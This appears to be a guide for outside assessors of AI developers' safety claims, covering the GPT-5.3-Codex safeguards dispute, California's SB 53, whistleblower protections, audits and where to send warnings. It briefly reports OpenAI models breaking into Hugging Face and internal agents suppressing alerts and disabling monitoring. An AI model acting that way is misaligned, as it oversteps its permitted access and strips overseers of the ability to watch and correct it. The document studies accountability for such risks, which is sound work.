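Writing down in advance what would settle a claim makes it harder for either side to change the question later. The log should also list each claim separately, because later events may affect only one of them. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a case from February 2026. Google had updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model, and the new version scored more than twice as high as Gemini 3 Pro on a reasoning benchmark. The Midas Project, a group that tracks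 whether AI companies keep their safety commitments, asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later added that Google had done further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe.

A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation, suggesting that the updated mode had been running on a new model. That casts doubt on Google's first claim but doesn't show whether the further evaluations took place. An assessor who had logged "Google says Deep Think is safe" would have had trouble deciding what to change.

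If D misses two review dates, the assessor can close the entry with a note that D has provided no evidence since January. Otherwise the unsupported claim will keep appearing beside D's score as if it were new.

### The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project also started one of the best-documented disputes of 2026. In February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards OpenAI requires at each level of capability. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without required safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research. It argued that this broke California's new AI safety law, SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

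The dispute is about two columns of a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). For models with High cybersecurity capability, the safeguards column includes protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. The risks column beside it includes the possibility that a model could get around OpenAI's monitoring, but only "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

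OpenAI replied that the condition applied to the safeguards too. In the safety report released with GPT-5.3-Codex, it called its own wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify the intended meaning. It believed that the safeguards weren't required because the model lacked long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company was confident it had complied with SB 53.

The Midas Project's reading fits the text better, because the column of safeguards contains no such condition. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, also thought the wording was clear. But OpenAI's reading has some support. The framework has a separate entry for long-range autonomy, which calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model also has High capabilities. That entry would add little if High cybersecurity capability were always enough by itself. An earlier outside analysis, *OpenAI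 rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, concluded only that High cybersecurity capability "probably" triggered the misalignment safeguards.

The timing counts against OpenAI whichever reading is right. OpenAI explained what it had meant only when it released a model that met the threshold, and a company that waits until then can choose the meaning that suits it. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rules before the release.

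Outsiders could check more in this dispute than they usually can. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that it monitored internal use of the model only after the fact, and that this would not be enough for a formal report on safeguards against the risks of internal deployment. The two sides therefore mostly disagreed about whether the requirement applied, not about whether OpenAI had met it.

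Nobody outside OpenAI could settle whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI had no robust test for it and relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of computer tasks. Its report contained evidence on both sides. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that the model was still producing new results after tens of hours of work on difficult cybersecurity tasks. But the model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios in one test by Irregular, a security company. OpenAI also told Nolan that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed its conclusion. Although that statement was public, outsiders could not check it without the experts' reasoning.

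An assessor could have recorded the alleged breach as disputed without deciding who was right about the wording. OpenAI's acknowledgment that its monitoring fell short was enough reason to withhold credit for misalignment safeguards.

### What happened after February

In July, two other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were now (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*). OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about whether the models had reached "Critical", the framework's highest level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development. It said it was conducting a review with outside advisers and would publish a technical report.

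The break-in doesn't prove the February allegation, because it involved more capable models. But OpenAI could no longer use the same defence for those models. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The disputed table described this kind of risk.

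California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards and failing to follow its internal policies. OpenAI told Boone that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, and that it had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

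The suit focuses on the July attack, so it may never establish what the table meant in February. Gallagher notes that no independent body can resolve such disputes before a company releases a model.

### Correcting errors and withdrawing credit

Nolan's February article is also an example of a visible correction. *Fortune*, which published it, moved OpenAI's denial higher, changed the headline to make clear that OpenAI disputed the allegation, and clarified what OpenAI had called ambiguous. A dated note at the end lists these changes but doesn't quote the old headline, so readers can't see how far the emphasis shifted. An assessor should print the old sentence beside the new one, give the reason for the change, and keep the earlier version available.

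Withdrawing credit is harder, because the assessor has to decide when the developer stopped deserving it. Suppose that in March D publishes a page where it describes both safeguards and states that the filter covers all five of its products. D earns five points for each description, for a total of 10 out of 20. In June a customer shows that the filter isn't running on one product.

| What the assessor finds | What it should change |
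|---|---|
| The filter never ran on that product | Remove the filter's five points from March onwards and mark the March score as wrong |
| The filter ran there until May | Leave the March score alone and publish a score of 5 that applies from May |
| D's page covered only four products, and the assessor misread it | Correct the assessor's own description and keep the points |

The discovery should also lower the assessor's trust in D's other claims. If outsiders had checked four of D's assurances and confirmed three, the earlier rule for small samples gave a reliability of 0.67. Another false assurance lowers it to 4/7, or about 0.57. Trust should fall further for claims that came from the same person or relied on the same internal checks as the false one.

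The assessor should also report who found the gap. D should lose the points either way, but it would have less reason to look for gaps if readers couldn't tell one that D reported itself from one that a customer exposed.

### California's ban on false safety statements

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, prohibits some false safety claims (text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). Developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations may not make "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Those with annual revenue above $500 million also may not make such statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident of a listed type, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people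 or cause over $1 billion in damage.

The law makes an exception for a developer's false statements if they were both made in good faith and "reasonable under the circumstances". If D's head of policy sincerely believed that the filter covered every product but never asked an engineer, the statement might be in good faith without being reasonable.

According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), the $1 million maximum penalty for breaking a framework also applies to each false statement, and only the attorney general can enforce the law. The penalty section, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025), covers only the large developers, so a smaller one could break the ban without facing it. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists the good-faith exception among the changes that narrowed the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million. Gallagher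 argues that $1 million does little to deter companies worth hundreds of billions. That is probably true of the fine alone, but an investigation could also reveal internal documents that a company would pay far more to keep private.

On a plain reading, the ban covers an email to an assessor, because the law doesn't limit it to public statements. D's claim about its filter concerns how it manages a catastrophic risk. Its claim about the weights probably does too, since the law requires large developers to cover in their frameworks how they protect unreleased weights from people inside and outside the company.

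A case over D's email would still be difficult. The attorney general would have to learn of the email, which is unlikely if the assessor has promised to keep it secret. The assessor can remove this obstacle by adding to its letter, "We may give your reply to a regulator." D could also argue that "we have a filter" was true even if the filter was a short list of banned words, though a literally true statement can still be misleading. A court might also decide that a law called the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act was meant only for statements to the public or the government.

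It may also be unclear which framework a company is legally required to follow. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is separate from its Preparedness Framework and uses the same thresholds as SB 53, 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the Preparedness Framework addresses thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Gallagher reports that Anthropic also wrote a separate, thinner document to satisfy the law. A company could therefore break a promise in its better-known framework without breaking the legally binding one, so an assessor should ask D which document is binding.

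One reader of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, worried that the ban would encourage companies to say nothing about catastrophic risk. Large developers can't stay entirely silent, because they have to publish a framework and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. But answering an assessor is voluntary, so D's lawyers might well advise against it. The assessor would lose little if this stopped only vague assurances, but it might also stop specific answers that the assessor could have checked.

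SB 53 may also help investigators later. A developer that redacts a document it publishes under the law must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

### Consumers and investors

Older laws also cover false assurances. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and states have similar laws. The Florida Attorney General, for example, has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that they falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe.

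These laws mainly protect people who buy or use a product, and an email that only an assessor has read can't have misled them. Once the assessor publishes the claim under D's name, customers may rely on it, and D has more to lose if it is false.

Securities law is similar. Investors who sue a company for fraud generally have to show that it made a false statement that mattered to them, and that it knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. A private email would rarely count as such a statement, but it could be useful evidence if D had told investors something different.

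Even subpoenas don't guarantee a quick answer, so an assessor shouldn't be surprised when its letters fail to get one. The California Attorney General complains that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office.

### Employees who know that a claim is false

If D's claim is false, some of its engineers probably know. SB 53 protects certain employees from retaliation for reporting concerns if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025), they can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to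 investigate or correct the problem. The California Legislature's *SB 53* also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

Outside assessors and journalists aren't on the list. If an engineer at D writes to the assessor, the assessor should explain that this law may not protect the conversation and suggest that the engineer speak to a lawyer before sending anything more.

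The protection also excludes contractors, the group for which it might be most useful. Legislators removed them while the bill was going through. When Anthropic's filters were off on the platforms where contractors talked to its models, they were the people most likely to see an answer that a filter should have blocked.

An employee's report may not reach the assessor either, because California exempts these reports from its public records law. The attorney general could know for months that D's claim was false while the assessor still had it logged as unverified.

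### Outside checks in laws and pledges

Some laws and pledges now require an outsider to check at least part of what developers do.

| Law or pledge | Outside check | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | None, but a developer must describe how it uses outside assessors | Large developers |
| Illinois SB 315 | An independent audit every year of compliance with the law's safety requirements | Large developers |
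| European code of practice for general-purpose AI | Model evaluations by qualified independent evaluators | Companies that sign the code |
| White House accord, September 2026 | An outside auditor, hired by 31 December 2026 | Companies that agree to it |

Charnock and colleagues describe the provisions of the Illinois law and the European code. A Reuters report of December 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, lists the six companies hiring auditors under the White House accord as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord is voluntary. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may be in place a month before the standards are set.

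The Illinois audit would be the most useful for D's claims, because it happens every year and doesn't depend on D's goodwill. But Gallagher warns that an audit is only as demanding as the rules it checks. If D's framework promised only "appropriate measures" against insiders, D could pass with weak protection. External evaluations of models under the European code are more likely to test the filter than to show who can copy the weights.

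An assessor should ask D who its auditor is, whether the audit covered both safeguards, and whether D will publish the result. Without those details, D's claim to have an auditor is no better supported than its claim to have a filter.

### The assessor's own legal risks

If D's claim proves false, it is safer and more informative for the assessor to print the facts with their dates than to write that D lied. Lying requires D to have known the truth, and the evidence usually doesn't show that. The assessor could write, "D told us in January that the filter covered all five products. In June we found that it had never run on one of them."

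Attributing an allegation to someone else gives limited protection, because English libel law generally treats a person who repeats an allegation as if they had made it. Writing "a former employee says that D's filter is fake" could still lead to a claim. The assessor should make the checks that Lord Nicholls listed for responsible publishers and be ready to correct mistakes quickly. English law lets a publisher offer a correction, an apology and compensation. If the offer is refused, it can be a defence, unless the publisher knew or had reason to believe that the statement was false. An assessor who leaves a finding online after D has disproved it is in a much weaker position.

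An assessor who publishes confidential information may be sued even if it is true. Charnock and colleagues recommend that agreements with evaluators protect good-faith work within the agreed scope and preserve the right to report serious concerns to the authorities. US federal law protects individuals from trade secret liability if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official solely to report a suspected violation of law, but this protection doesn't cover publishing the secret.

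The law is less clear about whether an assessor must warn others. American courts generally don't require people to warn strangers about a danger someone else created. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's highest court made an exception for therapists whose patients threaten someone, but the exception depended on the therapist's special relationship with the patient. A court probably wouldn't extend it to an assessor who learned about a weak filter. The moral case for warning people is much stronger, especially if the assessor is the only person outside D who knows.

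### Where a warning could go

Suppose D reveals in confidence that its filter doesn't run on the interface that business customers use. The assessor should first tell someone at D who can fix it. When METR found that Anthropic wasn't monitoring some of its AI agents' activity, for example, the company fixed the bug in less than 24 hours, according to Charnock and colleagues. But METR's public report described no formal procedure to follow if Anthropic had refused.

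Charnock and colleagues propose going first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or another oversight body, and in exceptional cases to a government body. Several public bodies could receive a warning about D.

| Recipient | Suitable warning | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| D's head of safety | A gap that D can fix itself | May play the problem down |
| D's board or safety committee | A serious gap that managers won't fix | May not be independent enough to act |
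| CAISI or the UK AI Security Institute | A technical weakness in a safeguard | Can test the safeguard but can't order D to fix it |
| California's attorney general | A false statement or a broken framework | May not reveal whether it is investigating |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | A critical safety incident | Usually requires that harm has already happened |
| Police or a public safety agency | An immediate threat to life | May need help to understand the danger |

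SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public, but the law defines those incidents narrowly. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, and an unfiltered product that nobody has misused doesn't count. No injury is required when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The office must also review developers' reports, but it only "may" review those from the public.

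A public warning should come last unless people need to protect themselves immediately, because it could lead attackers to the unfiltered interface before D closes it. If D refuses to act and no authority responds, the assessor may have to choose between keeping its promise and warning the public. It can avoid much of this problem by putting a clause in the confidentiality agreement before D reveals anything:

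> If we learn of a serious danger to the public, we will tell D's head of safety and its board. If D has not dealt with the danger within seven days, or sooner if lives are at immediate risk, we may give a government body the information it needs to act. We may also say publicly that we have done so.

If D won't accept such a clause, the assessor should decline the confidential information and publish the review without it.
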